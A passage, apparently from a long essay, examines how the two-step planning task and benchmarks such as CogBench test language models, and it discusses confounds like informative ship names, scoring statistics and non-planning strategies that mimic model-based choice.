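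A prompt with neutral names can still give away the strategy in its instructions. In the prompt from *Centaur* (2024), which introduced the model of the same name, the player picks a rocket ship by pressing a button. The instructions state that treasure depends only on the alien, and that a player who wants a particular alien should pick the ship most likely to reach its planet. The player still has to learn which ship that is, but a high score would show that the player can follow a description of planning, which is a weaker result than choosing to plan without being told. The same concern applies to people given such instructions.

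Two other changes keep the planet names and use them to tell the explanations apart. The experimenter could name each ship after the planet it reaches only 30% of the time. A player that follows the names would then show the reverse of the usual pattern, with stay probabilities of 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the order of the table above, while a player that has learned the real odds would still show the usual pattern. Alternatively, the experimenter could set both ships to 50/50 and count arrival at the named planet as "common". The choice of ship then doesn't affect where the player lands, so a planner that has learned this has no reason to respond to the transition.

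| Design | Interaction if the player follows the names | Interaction if the player has learned the odds and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ship named after its usual planet | +2 | positive |
| Ship named after its unusual planet | −2 | positive |
| Ship named after a planet, odds 50/50 | +2 | about 0 |
| Neutral names | the rule doesn't apply | positive |

With the misleading names, the player has to overrule the plain meaning of the text, so a low score might come from trusting the prompt and not from an inability to plan. The 50/50 version is less open to this objection, but it can only expose a false positive, because a player that chooses at random will also have an interaction near zero there. An experimenter would therefore also want to run the neutral version, to see whether the same language model can get a positive score when it has to learn the odds.

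Scoring the rounds separately would also help. With neutral names, a player can't know in round 2 which ship usually goes where, so an interaction that comes from learning should be absent at first and grow as the diary gets longer. A player that uses informative names can show the full interaction from round 2. Both tests by Binz and Schulz pool the rounds, which hides this difference. A 20-round game also has few late rounds to examine, so a longer game would make the comparison easier.

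Whether the prompt should state the 70/30 odds for each ship depends on what the study is meant to test. Stating them tests whether a player can use a map it is given, while leaving them out requires the player to build the map from experience. Daw and colleagues' instructions to people were somewhere in between. A study of language models could run both versions, and a model that scores well only when the prompt states the odds can presumably use a map but not build one.

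A language model may favour one letter, or the option that comes first, so it makes sense to vary both between runs. Coda-Forno and colleagues draw the letters at random in one of their other tasks for this reason. It is also better to test several cover stories than just two. Binz and Schulz tried twelve versions of the prompt for their gambling problems and twelve for a slot-machine task, but only one alternative for the two-step task. They had good reason to suspect that a story could change GPT-3's choices, because replacing the casino with investment funds in the slot-machine task made its choices more cautious.

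### The wine casks

Binz and Schulz themselves give a reason to doubt that GPT-3 had learned a model of its environment. After the two-step task, they tested whether GPT-3 could use such a model to reason about causes. They adapted an experiment by Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer on the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen.

The prompt lists 20 wine casks and records whether substances A, B and C were present in each. It then adds information from "previous research". In one condition, A causes both B and C (a common cause), and in the other, B causes A, which causes C (a causal chain). Finally, GPT-3 has to estimate how many of 20 new, hypothetical casks contain C. In some versions of the question, someone has added B to these casks by hand, and in others, someone has only observed whether B is there.

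In an invented example, the first substance in each diagram is present in half of the casks, and an effect is present 90% of the time when its cause is and 10% of the time when it isn't. When A is the common cause of B and C, finding B makes A likely, so the correct estimate is that about 16 of the 20 casks contain C. Adding B by hand doesn't change the probability of A, so the estimate should stay at 10. In the chain, B causes A and A causes C, so the answer is about 16 whether someone found B or added it.

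People are sensitive to this difference. GPT-3 was partly right in the common-cause condition. It gave the right kind of answer when someone added B, and it raised its estimate of C when someone observed B. When someone observed that B was absent, it should have lowered the estimate (to about 4 casks with the numbers above), but it did not. In the chain condition, it made the same predictions as in the common-cause condition, although the causal arrow between A and B now pointed the other way. Binz and Schulz infer that GPT-3 used none of the information about causes and that its correct answers in the first condition were probably accidental.

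The wine-cask prompt spells out the causal structure, so GPT-3 only had to apply it, whereas a player in the two-step task builds up expectations over repeated choices. A system could manage one task and fail at the other. Some of GPT-3's answers about the wine casks fitted a causal model, but they stayed the same when Binz and Schulz changed the causal structure, which showed that GPT-3 wasn't using one. The comparable test in the two-step task would be to change where the ships go, whereas the carpet story changed the wording and kept the same transitions.

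### Cautions and a commentary

Binz and Schulz were aware of the general danger and compared GPT-3 to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reacting to the people watching it. They also found that small changes to well-known reasoning puzzles could make GPT-3 answer wrongly. In one puzzle, the player has to pick which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 picked the right pair when the prompt listed the cards in the usual order, but a wrong pair when the order changed.

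Binz and Schulz preferred tasks like the two-step game partly because a program writes each prompt afresh, so GPT-3 can't have seen that exact text in training. This protects against memorised answers, but GPT-3 could still rely on a cue that the program puts into every prompt, such as a ship whose name includes its destination.

Binz and Schulz give two further cautions in the preprint. First, tasks from the psychology literature may be too easy, in which case good results would reveal more about the tasks than about GPT-3. Second, GPT-3 gave the obvious but wrong answer to all three short puzzles in another test. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. GPT-3 answered that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Binz and Schulz note that these errors are at odds with the deliberate reasoning they had inferred from the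 two-step task.

They also ask, but leave open, whether GPT-3 should count as one participant or many, since it is a single network that learned from text by a great many people.

Richard Shiffrin and Melanie Mitchell discuss the study in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary in the same journal. They call it an "admirable first step", but regret that it doesn't explain why GPT-3 succeeded on some tasks and failed on others. They find this understandable, since behavioural scientists have used such experiments on people for more than a century and still have much to learn.

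In one respect, the problem is easier with a language model. A person who has played 20 rounds can't replay the last one with a different memory, but an experimenter could give GPT-3 the same first 18 lines of a diary, change only the planet where the last treasure turned up or the name of the ship, and ask the same question again. If the answer changes when only the ship's name does, the name must have influenced the choice.

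## Comparing many models: CogBench and other batteries

GPT-3's score is weak evidence about other language models, so Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the same experiments to many of them. Their February 2024 preprint covers 35 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and many models derived from Meta's LLaMA-2. The conference version, published later that year, covers 40, and its abstract gives the same main conclusions.

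### Seven experiments and ten measures

CogBench turns seven psychology experiments into text. Each experiment gives one or two measures of behavior, and most also give a measure of performance.

| Experiment | What the player does | Behavioural measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Estimates which of two urns a ball came from | Weight on prior odds, weight on new evidence |
| Horizon task | Picks between two slot machines with one or six choices to go | Directed exploration, random exploration |
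| Restless bandit | Picks between two slot machines that swap pay-offs every 18 to 22 trials, and reports its confidence | How well confidence matches accuracy |
| Instrumental learning | Learns about four pairs of slot machines in mixed order | Learning rate, optimism bias |
| Two-step task | Picks a spaceship, then an alien | Interaction coefficient |
| Temporal discounting | Picks between money now and more money later | Preference for the earlier sum |
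| Balloon task | Inflates a balloon for points and loses them if it bursts | Risk-taking |

Each language model plays the 20-round two-step game 100 times, but does the balloon task, the restless bandit and instrumental learning only 10 times each. Coda-Forno and colleagues shortened some experiments because some models could read only a limited amount of text. In the restless bandit, for example, a language model plays about 80 trials, compared with 400 for a person.

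CogBench puts the results on a common scale, where 0 is the score of a player that chooses at random and 1 is the score of the average person. A performance score of 2 means a model beat the random player by twice as much as the average person does. On a behavioural measure, a score of 2 isn't necessarily better than 1, because it may just mean twice as much risk-taking.

### High earnings without exploration

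The horizon task shows why it helps to measure behaviour as well as earnings. The player first sees four payouts from two slot machines and then makes either one choice or six. In some games, three payouts come from one machine and one comes from the other. With six choices left, it may be worth trying the less familiar machine first, because the player can keep using it if it turns out to be good, but with only one choice left, the player can't use what it learns.

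When people have more choices left, they pick the less familiar machine more often, which is called directed exploration. Their choices also follow the observed payouts less closely, which is called random exploration.

Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 earned more than people in this task but showed no sign of directed exploration. The CogBench preprint looks closely at seven well-known models, and nearly all of them showed the same pattern. Only Google's text-bison failed to earn more than people. Only LLaMA-2-70-chat explored as much as people on either measure, directed or random, and its random exploration was higher than theirs.

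A player can win more by exploring less because these games are short and the player sees four payouts before making any choices. Suppose that payouts from each machine have a standard deviation of 8 dollars and that one machine pays 8 dollars more on average. A player that picks the machine with the higher average so far will be right 84% of the time after two payouts from each machine, and 81% of the time after three from one and one from the other. People choose less consistently than this and lose money as a result, which a language model at temperature 0 avoids.

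The temperature also affects how to interpret the exploration measures. Psychologists interpret "random" exploration in people as noise that helps them explore, but a model at temperature 0 can't choose at random. LLaMA-2-70-chat's high score on this measure must therefore come from a systematic response to the prompt. For instance, its choices might depend less on the payouts when the prompt mentions six rounds.

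The balloon task provides an even clearer example of models earning the same amount while behaving differently. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version performed equally well but were at opposite extremes of risk-taking. Some models in CogBench never inflate the balloon, and others inflate it until it bursts. Both strategies earn nothing, so a benchmark that recorded only points would give them the same score.

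Even here, the behavioural measure could mislead. Coda-Forno and colleagues' prompt has the model answer 0 to inflate the balloon and 1 to skip. A model that prefers the digit 0 for some unrelated reason would appear reckless, and one that prefers 1 would appear extremely cautious. Swapping the digits between runs would separate a preference for a digit from a preference for risk.

### Two-step scores above the human average

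On the two-step task, the proprietary models that could solve it were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 scored well above people. This doesn't show that GPT-4 gave more weight to planning than people do, because the interaction coefficient also rises when a player chooses more consistently or learns faster from each outcome. CogBench gives reasons to expect both, since the temperature was 0 throughout and the well-known models generally had high learning rates in the instrumental learning task.

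The worked trial from the section on scoring illustrates how much this could matter. Its coefficient, in log-odds, was 0.8 × α × β × w. With a learning rate α of 0.5 and Daw and colleagues' median human values for β and w (5.19 and 0.39), the coefficient is 0.81. For a player with the same w but twice the β and a learning rate of 0.9, it is 2.9. On a scale where the first player scores 1, the second would score 3.6, even though both give planning the same weight.

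The preprint cites Daw and colleagues for the task, but its description of the task doesn't specify whose choices set the human average of 1. If they came from people in the standard laboratory version, GPT-4 had an easier test, because the ships' names gave it the destinations that those people had to learn.

Chance may also produce substantial differences between models. A hundred games give 1,900 pairs of consecutive rounds, of which about 570 begin with a rare transition. If a model stays about half the time and the pairs are independent, the standard error of its interaction is about 5 percentage points. Two models would then need to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That is large compared with GPT-3's interaction in the spaceship version, which was at most about 21 points.

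### Why would planners earn more?

Coda-Forno and colleagues observe that language models that do well on the two-step task also tend to be model-based, and suggest that performance can indicate model-basedness in this task. But they also note that planning does not increase reward in their version, so it can't explain why some language models earn more than others.

More likely, both scores depend on whether a model can use the diary at all. A player can beat chance mainly by learning which aliens are good, which takes no planning. A model that ignores the diary will earn about as much as a random player, and its interaction will be near zero. One that reads it properly can pick better aliens and also respond to where the last treasure turned up. Across models of very different abilities, earnings and model-based scores would then rise together even though planning adds nothing to earnings.

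An experimenter could check this by comparing only the models that choose aliens well. If the link between earnings and the interaction coefficient disappeared among them, diary reading would be the better explanation. The experimenter could also score the two stages separately, by counting how often each model picks the better alien on the planet where it lands.

The performance scores are also noisy, because skilled play on the two-step task earns little more than random play. Suppose the average person finds treasure on 55% of rounds and a random player on 50%. One unit on CogBench's scale is then only 5 percentage points. Over 2,000 rounds, a model that really plays as well as the average person could score between about 0.56 and 1.44 by luck alone.

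### Does size make a model more model-based?

The preprint's main finding about the two-step task is that larger models score higher. It comes from a multi-level regression that predicts each model's score from features such as its number of parameters and accounts for some models being fine-tuned versions of others. The coefficient for parameter count was 0.481 ± 0.22, with a z of 4.2. These figures are consistent with each other if 0.22 is the margin of a 95% interval, which would run from about 0.26 to 0.70. The size of the training set and training on code had no significant effect.

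(The preprint also reports that size predicts overall performance, with a coefficient of 0.277 ± 0.39 and a z of 14.1. These figures can't both be right. An interval of ± 0.039 would fit the z, so this is probably a misplaced zero.)

Some of the model sizes are guesses. According to the appendix, the features reflect the researchers' "best available knowledge". It lists GPT-4 at 1,760 billion parameters, which OpenAI had not published. It also lists Claude-2 with exactly twice the parameters and training data of Claude-1, which looks like another estimate.

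GPT-4's supposed size matters a great deal because it is far larger than any other in the table. The next largest model has 340 billion parameters, and the average is about 99 billion. If the regression used raw parameter counts, GPT-4 alone accounts for about 92% of the variation in size, measured as squared distance from the average. If it used logarithms, GPT-4's share is about 27%, which is still large for one of 35 models. GPT-4 also had a very high two-step score, so it would be useful to see the result without it.

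The 35 entries are also far from independent. The table lists 24 of them as LLaMA-2 models or derivatives. Ten of those are from one project, LongLoRA, whose versions differ mainly in how much text they can process. Fine-tuning doesn't normally change the number of parameters, so these variants add little information about size. Counting each base model once at each size leaves only twelve entries. The multi-level regression is meant to account for this dependence, but it can't add information about sizes that nobody tested.

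Size is also hard to separate from who made the model. In the table, all six closed models have at least 100 billion parameters, and no open model has more than 70 billion. The closed models also differ from the open ones in their training data and in the work done on them before release. A regression can include both size and openness, but because the two groups don't overlap in size, it relies on the assumption that the effect of size follows the same line in both. Comparisons within LLaMA-2 are cleaner, since Meta released it at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with about the same amount of training data. A steady rise across those three would be better evidence for an effect of size than the gap between LLaMA-2 and GPT-4.

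The lack of a detected effect for training data or code is weak evidence that neither has one. All 24 LLaMA-2 entries were trained on between 2 and 2.5 trillion tokens, so there is little variation from which to estimate an effect. Only three entries count as trained on code, all from the CodeLlama series, so a moderate benefit from code could easily go unnoticed.

If larger models really do have higher interaction coefficients, it may be because they plan more, or because they read the diary more accurately and follow the planet names more reliably. Comparing model sizes with neutral ship names would help distinguish these explanations.

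### What fine-tuning changes

CogBench also compares models with and without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that uses people's ratings of answers to adjust a model. The preprint reports that, on average, models with RLHF behave about twice as much like people as models without it. This figure comes from a two-dimensional map of the ten behavioural measures, made with a method that can distort distances. When Coda-Forno and colleagues measured distances directly on the ten measures, models with RLHF were only 11.7% closer to people. The second figure seems more trustworthy, and the researchers say the map is mainly for visualization.

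Comparing LLaMA-2-70 with its chat version is more informative than averaging over unrelated models, because both versions start from the same network. They performed similarly across the tasks but differed markedly in risk-taking, temporal discounting and random exploration. Fine-tuning can evidently change how a model chooses without much changing how well it performs. A model-based score for one version may therefore not hold for another.

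We also don't know what such scores predict outside the experiments. People's risk-taking in the balloon task correlates with the risks they report taking in real life, but Coda-Forno and colleagues wrote that no one had yet shown such links for language models. A model that never inflates the balloon might be just as likely as any other to recommend a risky investment.

### Asking for reasoning before the choice

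In the standard version of CogBench, a language model must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so it can't write down intermediate steps. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they asked five models (GPT-4, text-bison, Claude-1, Claude-2 and LLaMA-2) to reason before answering.

CogBench tested two prompting techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to break the problem into smaller steps and reason through each one, in at most 100 words. "Take a step back" prompting asks the model to first state the key concepts and principles behind the question and then reason from them, using at most 60 words for each part.

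| Instruction | Change in accuracy on probabilistic reasoning | Change in two-step score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +9.01% | +64.59% |
| Take a step back | +3.10% | +118.59% |

Both instructions raised both measures, but chain of thought helped more with probabilities and taking a step back helped more with the two-step score. The researchers suggest that working step by step suits arithmetic, while stating the principles helps a model represent the task's structure. They call this only an initial observation.

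The percentages can mislead when the starting point is close to zero. A rise from 0.10 to 0.22 and a rise from 1.0 to 2.2 are both 120%, but the first might make little difference to how a model plays. The figures are also weighted averages, in which models with more precise estimates count for more. If one of the five models had half the standard error of each of the others, it would receive half the total weight. The gap between the two instructions could therefore depend largely on one or two models.

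The higher scores still suggest that a single-token answer can understate what a language model can do. If the same network scores twice as high after writing about a hundred words, its original score partly measured how much it could work out without writing anything first. People in the laboratory had two seconds per choice, but they could also think between rounds.

It is less clear what the written reasoning improved. A model might have used it to compare the planets and pick the ship most likely to reach the better one. Or it might have just named the planet where the last treasure turned up, which also raises the score in CogBench's version. Testing models with neutral ship names would show whether reasoning still helps when they have to learn the odds.

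When models could answer freely, some ignored the word limit, and some began to produce erratic text and did not recover. The researchers chose the five models partly because they expected smaller ones to be more erratic when allowed to reason. The gains may therefore not apply to the weaker models that make up most of CogBench.

### Studies of newer models

The models in the CogBench preprint date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The organisation METR measures AI systems by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks they can complete half the time. It has estimated about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Many newer models also write out long reasoning before they answer, without being told to, and CogBench's prompting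 experiment suggests that this could change their two-step scores considerably.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) compares language models, with and without extended thinking, to people on two slot-machine tasks. Each machine's pay-offs stay the same throughout the first task but change during the second.

When the pay-offs stayed the same, basic language models accumulated about as much regret as people, where regret is how much a player loses by not always choosing the best machine. Thinking raised the models' directed exploration to human levels. When the pay-offs changed, the basic models accumulated regret much faster than people. Thinking narrowed this gap and in some conditions closed it, but the models still explored less effectively than people.

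This second result seems more relevant to the two-step task, where the aliens' chances of giving treasure also change. A player has to keep checking aliens that rarely gave treasure earlier, because they may have improved. Otherwise its estimates of what each planet is worth will become outdated, and it will choose the wrong ship even if it plans perfectly. A reasoning model could therefore plan well and still earn little because it explores too little.

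*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with three language models, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview, on the Iowa Gambling Task. In this task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards and has to learn which decks pay off in the long run. Each model played as 48 simulated participants with ordinary prompts and another 48 with chain-of-thought prompts.

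The decks are usually named A, B, C and D, and a language model may have learned in training which of them are good. Zhang and colleagues replaced the names with random three-letter strings and varied which string belonged to which deck. CogBench has no similar precaution for its ships.

DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more on average than the students. They did no better or worse than the 48 students with the highest winnings, whom the researchers call experts. These comparisons favour the language models in one respect, because the researchers left out conditions in which GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview kept repeating poor choices. They did not similarly remove the weakest students from the full human sample.

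The researchers fitted several learning models to the players' choices. The best-fitting learning model described both the language models and the people. According to its parameters, people were better at combining outcomes over time, while the language models chose more consistently. The language models were also more sensitive to the size of gains and losses than the students in general, though about as sensitive as the experts.

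The difference in consistency supports the doubt about GPT-4's two-step score. If language models rely more on recent outcomes than people do, a simple regression on the previous trial will explain more of their choices than of people's.

Slot machine and card deck tasks offer only a few fixed options, whereas *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) studies exploration in an open-ended task. It distinguishes exploring options because they are uncertain from "empowerment", which roughly means choosing what opens up the most further possibilities. It analyses choices and also uses sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into simpler features, to look for the values that guide exploration. Evidence from internal activity could also help with the two-step task, because two players can make the same choices for different reasons.

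None of these three studies uses the two-step task, so they can't show whether newer models would score higher or lower on it than GPT-4. But their results make it doubtful that a single trend describes all forms of learning and choice. Longer reasoning helped with exploration in one environment but was not enough in another, and high winnings on the card decks coincided with weaker use of past outcomes.

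### Broader batteries

Other batteries cover more of cognition. *Cognitive Assessment of Language Models* draws on tests that psychologists use to assess patients and covers areas such as attention, memory, numerical reasoning and executive function (roughly, control of one's own thinking and actions). Results varied widely between areas. Models with more parameters did better on executive function, reasoning and memory.

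This is consistent with CogBench's finding about size, but it also makes that finding harder to interpret. A text version of the two-step task requires a player to remember a diary, follow instructions and combine several facts. If larger models are better at all of these, their two-step scores can rise without any specific change in how they weigh planning against past reward. A researcher with memory and reasoning scores for the same models could check whether size still predicts the interaction coefficient after controlling for those scores.

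The two-step task also appears in *S1CogBench* (2026), a set of 24 tasks in ten areas. For each task, the benchmark specifies the information visible at each decision, the allowed answers, the feedback, the stopping rule and the unit of scoring. It also identifies the original study and the dataset or version of the task used. These details make it easier to notice when a text version differs from the experiment given to people.

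*S1CogBench* also tests models in two modes. In autonomous mode, the model plays the task itself, as the language models in CogBench do. In human-prediction mode, it predicts what a person chose. Three of the tasks come in both modes: the horizon task, a card-sorting test and Mouselab, in which players uncover information before deciding. A model could do well in one mode and poorly in the other, because a person who explores too much makes choices that the model might never make itself.

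## Strategies that earn a high score without planning

If the ships have neutral names, a player can't tell which one to take just by reading the last line of the diary. But a player can also learn through practice which ship to take after each kind of result, without predicting where it will go. Akam and colleagues describe two such strategies, and both produce the interaction between reward and transition.

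The examples below use their simplified task, which has one option per planet. The blue ship flies to the red planet 80% of the time and to the purple planet otherwise, and the green ship does the reverse. The good planet has an 80% chance of treasure and the bad planet has a 20% chance, and the two swap roles every 50 trials.

### Treasure as a cue

In the simpler strategy, the player uses the last result as a signal for the next choice. There are four signals, because the player has found either treasure or nothing, on either red or purple. For each signal, the player keeps a value for each ship and updates it by ordinary model-free learning. Akam and colleagues call this player "reward-as-cue".

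When the player finds treasure on the red planet, red becomes more likely to be the good planet. If the player has been visiting both planets equally often, the blue ship will bring treasure about 61% of the time on the next trial and the green ship about 39%. These figures ignore the small chance that the planets have just swapped roles. By trying both ships many times after finding treasure on red, the player will come to prefer blue without having to learn where it usually flies.

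After enough practice, the player follows a fixed rule. It takes blue after treasure on red or nothing on purple, and green after treasure on purple or nothing on red. (Ships named after their destinations give a language model the same rule without any practice.)

| Trial | Ship taken | What happened | Next ship | Stay or switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | Red (common), treasure | Blue | Stay |
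| 2 | Blue | Purple (rare), treasure | Green | Switch |
| 3 | Green | Purple (common), nothing | Blue | Switch |
| 4 | Blue | Purple (rare), nothing | Blue | Stay |
| 5 | Blue | Red (common), nothing | Green | Switch |

The first four trials cover every combination of transition and outcome, and in each the player makes the choice a planner would make. This way of responding works whichever planet is currently good, so the player doesn't need to revise its values when that changes.

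Only the latest trial affects this player's choice. A planner's choices also depend on earlier trials, whose influence gradually fades, so a regression that includes several past trials can tell the two apart.

### Working out which planet is good

The other strategy is harder to detect. The "latent-state" player assumes that one planet is good and the other bad. It can't directly observe which is which (hence "latent"), so it uses each result to update the probability that red is the good one. It then takes blue if red is more likely to be good, and green otherwise.

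Treasure is four times as likely on the good planet as on the bad one (80% against 20%). Finding treasure on red, or nothing on purple, therefore multiplies the odds that red is good by four. Finding treasure on purple, or nothing on red, divides them by four. After each trial, the player also allows for a small chance that the planets have swapped, here 3%, which moves its estimate slightly back towards 50%. Starting from even odds, the same five trials give:

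| Trial | What happened | Odds that red is good | Estimate after allowing for a swap | Next ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treasure on red | × 4 | 78% | Blue |
| 2 | Treasure on purple | ÷ 4 | 47% | Green |
| 3 | Nothing on purple | × 4 | 77% | Blue |
| 4 | Nothing on purple | × 4 | 90% | Blue |
| 5 | Nothing on red | ÷ 4 | 69% | Blue |

The two players choose the same ships through trial 5. The cue player then switches because of one bad result, while the latent-state player stays because the earlier trials still favour red. A planner with a learning rate of 0.5 and starting values of 0.5 for both planets would also stay. It would agree with the latent-state player after every trial except trial 2, when it would have no preference.

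The latent-state player estimates only which planet is good. It then follows fixed habits, choosing the blue ship if the red planet is good and the green ship if the purple planet is good, without calculating where either ship will go. Akam and colleagues gave their simulated player these habits from the start and did not simulate how it would acquire them.

With settings tuned to maximize reward, the planner found treasure on 65% of trials in the simplified task, and the simplest model-free learner found it on 59%. The latent-state player did about as well as the planner, and the cue player did better than the simplest learner. Anyone who practises this version for long enough therefore has a reason to adopt either of the last two strategies.

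Akam and colleagues could still tell the latent-state player from the planner by fitting a model of each to the choices. But they had 100,000 simulated trials from each player, compared with the 2,000 rounds behind a CogBench score, and the differences in fit were small, particularly on the original task.

### Do people play this way?

Akam and colleagues doubt that these strategies explain most of the results from people. A typical session has only about 200 trials, and experimenters usually explain the task's structure beforehand, which encourages planning. In the original task, the location of the last treasure is also a weak clue to which ship is better. If one planet gives treasure 62.5% of the time and the other 37.5%, as their latent-state player assumes on that task, then after treasure on the red planet the blue ship would win about 51% of the time and the green ship about 49%. To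 detect that gap by trial and error, a player would need roughly 3,000 trials with each ship after treasure on red, compared with about 40 in the simplified task.

A demanding second task normally reduces model-based choice, but it no longer does so after extensive training. Akam and colleagues suggest that practised players may have replaced planning with a latent-state habit, which would take less effort and keep the score high.

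The latent-state strategy looks very much like planning on the original task too, if the player already has the right habits. People have had little chance to acquire those habits, so the strategy is unlikely to explain the human results. A language model plays even fewer rounds but has had far more prior training, so whether that training could have supplied the habits has to be examined separately.

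### A network that learned the pattern from reward

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network trained only by model-free reinforcement learning can produce the model-based pattern. The network was small and recurrent, meaning that its activity at one step feeds into the next. At each step, it received its current location, its last action and the reward that followed.

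The network played many games of ten rounds each. Each ship reached its usual planet 75% of the time. The good planet gave a reward on 90% of visits, and the other on 10%. The good planet varied at random from game to game, but each ship's usual planet stayed the same.

The network learned in two ways. During training, an algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, over many games so that actions leading to more reward became more likely. Within a game, the weights stayed fixed, but each new result changed the activity of the units, which affected the next choice.

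Wang and colleagues then froze the network's weights and reset its activity at the start of each test game. The network could still adapt to a new game, and they describe the pattern of its stay probabilities as perfectly model-based. When the network no longer received the reward as an input, its performance fell to chance.

A single running count would be enough to play these games well. The count goes up by one for every reward on red or blank on purple, and down by one for every blank on red or reward on purple. With 90/10 odds, a count of +1 means that red is the good planet with a probability of 90%, and a count of +2 raises this to almost 99%. The network could follow this latent-state strategy by keeping the count in its activity and using its weights to turn a positive count into a choice of the blue ship. It had no need to represent the routes separately, because they never changed.

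Wang and colleagues cite Akam and colleagues and suspect that their own network works in roughly this way, but they did not test it. Their design also has the weakness that Akam and colleagues found in the standard regression, so the interaction alone can't rule out a player that simply repeats rewarded choices. This is probably not the explanation here, because such a player would also show a clear overall effect of reward.

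Another of their experiments shows that a frozen network can do more than apply a fixed response. The network chose between two slot machines whose chances of paying out changed slowly in some games and quickly in others. Learning models fitted to its choices gave higher learning rates in the fast-changing games, though its weights were the same in both. The network had in effect learned to adjust its learning rate to how quickly the chances changed, which a hybrid model with one fixed α may miss.

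### What "model-free" could mean for a frozen language model

A language model's weights are also fixed while it plays the two-step task. Unlike Wang and colleagues' recurrent network, it learned mostly from text, and at each choice it can draw on the full record of earlier trials in its prompt. The recurrent network had to carry whatever it needed forward in its activity.

This undermines the usual description of model-free learning as storing a value for each action. With a learning rate of 0.5, a simple learner's value for a ship is roughly a weighted average of past outcomes, where the latest flight on that ship counts for a half, the one before for a quarter, and so on. A language model could calculate the same average from the diary at each choice, without storing anything between rounds. Calculating at the moment of choice, often a mark of planning, therefore doesn't distinguish planning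 from model-free learning here.

They still use different information. Take an invented diary of ten rounds, with one alien on each planet:

| Ship | Flights to red | Flights to purple |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 3, of which 1 found treasure | 2, of which 2 found treasure |
| Green | 2, of which 0 found treasure | 3, of which 2 found treasure |

A player that counts treasure by ship finds it on three in five blue flights and two in five green flights, so it takes blue. A player that counts treasure by planet finds it on one in five visits to red and four in five visits to purple. It then counts the flights and estimates that blue reaches purple 40% of the time and green 60%. That gives blue a 44% chance of treasure (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80%) and green a 56% chance, so this player takes green.

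Both players read the same ten lines, and neither needs a value from an earlier round. For a frozen language model, it seems reasonable to call a choice of ship model-free if it depends on which ship preceded each treasure and would not change if the diary named different planets. The choice is model-based if it depends on where the treasure was and where each ship has tended to fly. This definition does not depend on how the network was trained or where it stores information.

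By this definition, the latent-state player falls in between. It uses the planets but not the flights, because it already knows which ship goes with which planet. A language model can't have learned that pairing in training if the experimenter gives the ships new, meaningless names in every game and pairs them with the planets at random. Twenty rounds are also far too few to discover it by trial and error from reward, so the flights in the diary are the only practical source unless the instructions reveal the pairing. A clear interaction late in such games would therefore be better evidence of planning in a language model than the same result would be in an animal that has practised one fixed version for weeks.

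CogBench's scores don't meet this condition, because the ship names supply the pairing. The latent-state strategy is therefore another possible explanation for them.

### Does it matter how the network learned?

A good reply is that a network is planning if its activity combines transitions and rewards to arrive at the right ship, even if the training algorithm was model-free. People, too, presumably acquired some of their ability to plan through trial and error. On this view, insisting on the training history confuses how a procedure arose with what it does.

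Wang and colleagues mention work by Roman Ilin and others in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a standard way of calculating the best route. Because the maze changes each time, a network can't rely on one fixed response per situation, so varied training may favour something closer to real planning. Wang and colleagues expect networks trained on varied but related tasks to end up in a "grey area" between model-free and model-based learning.

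*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence that the same training method can produce both habits and goal-directed responses. The researchers built an agent from two recurrent networks of the same size and trained both at once with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adding noise that pushed one network towards simpler behaviour. In a navigation task, that network learned to ignore the cue for the current goal, while the other learned to use it. When the researchers disabled the network that used the cue, the agent went to the more common goal regardless of the cue.

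But the reply depends on a condition, and a high model-based score doesn't show that the condition holds. The latent-state player gets the same score without combining transitions and rewards. Akam and colleagues call its latent state "a form of world model", but they reserve "model-based" for agents that predict which state will follow an action. They add that the distinction is better seen as a spectrum.

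The two players behave differently when the ships' routes change, and this matters more than the choice of word. If blue starts flying to purple most of the time, the latent-state player will still take blue whenever red is good, and will keep landing on the wrong planet. A player that works from recent flights will soon take green instead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task whose designers made the routes reverse occasionally, partly to block such habits. Wang and colleagues kept the routes constant, so their result can't show which kind of player their network was.

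### People who understand the task

The human results that language models are compared with have the opposite problem, because a player that plans may look like one that doesn't.

Feher da Silva and Hare discovered this by accident. In their blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they describe designing a two-step task to study habits and finding negative effects of reward, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story with causes and effects. In the magic carpet version, each carpet flies to a particular mountain, but strong winds there occasionally force it to land on the other one. The story gave players a reason for the rare transitions, whereas earlier players had seen only abstract symbols and probabilities. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a story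 with the same plot.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, presented early results from 45 people who played either the carpet version or a spaceship version. The transition and reward probabilities were those of the original task. They compared the fitted weights with those from two earlier groups:

| Group | Median model-based weight | Middle half of players |
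|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues (17 people) | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues (206 people) | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpets | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
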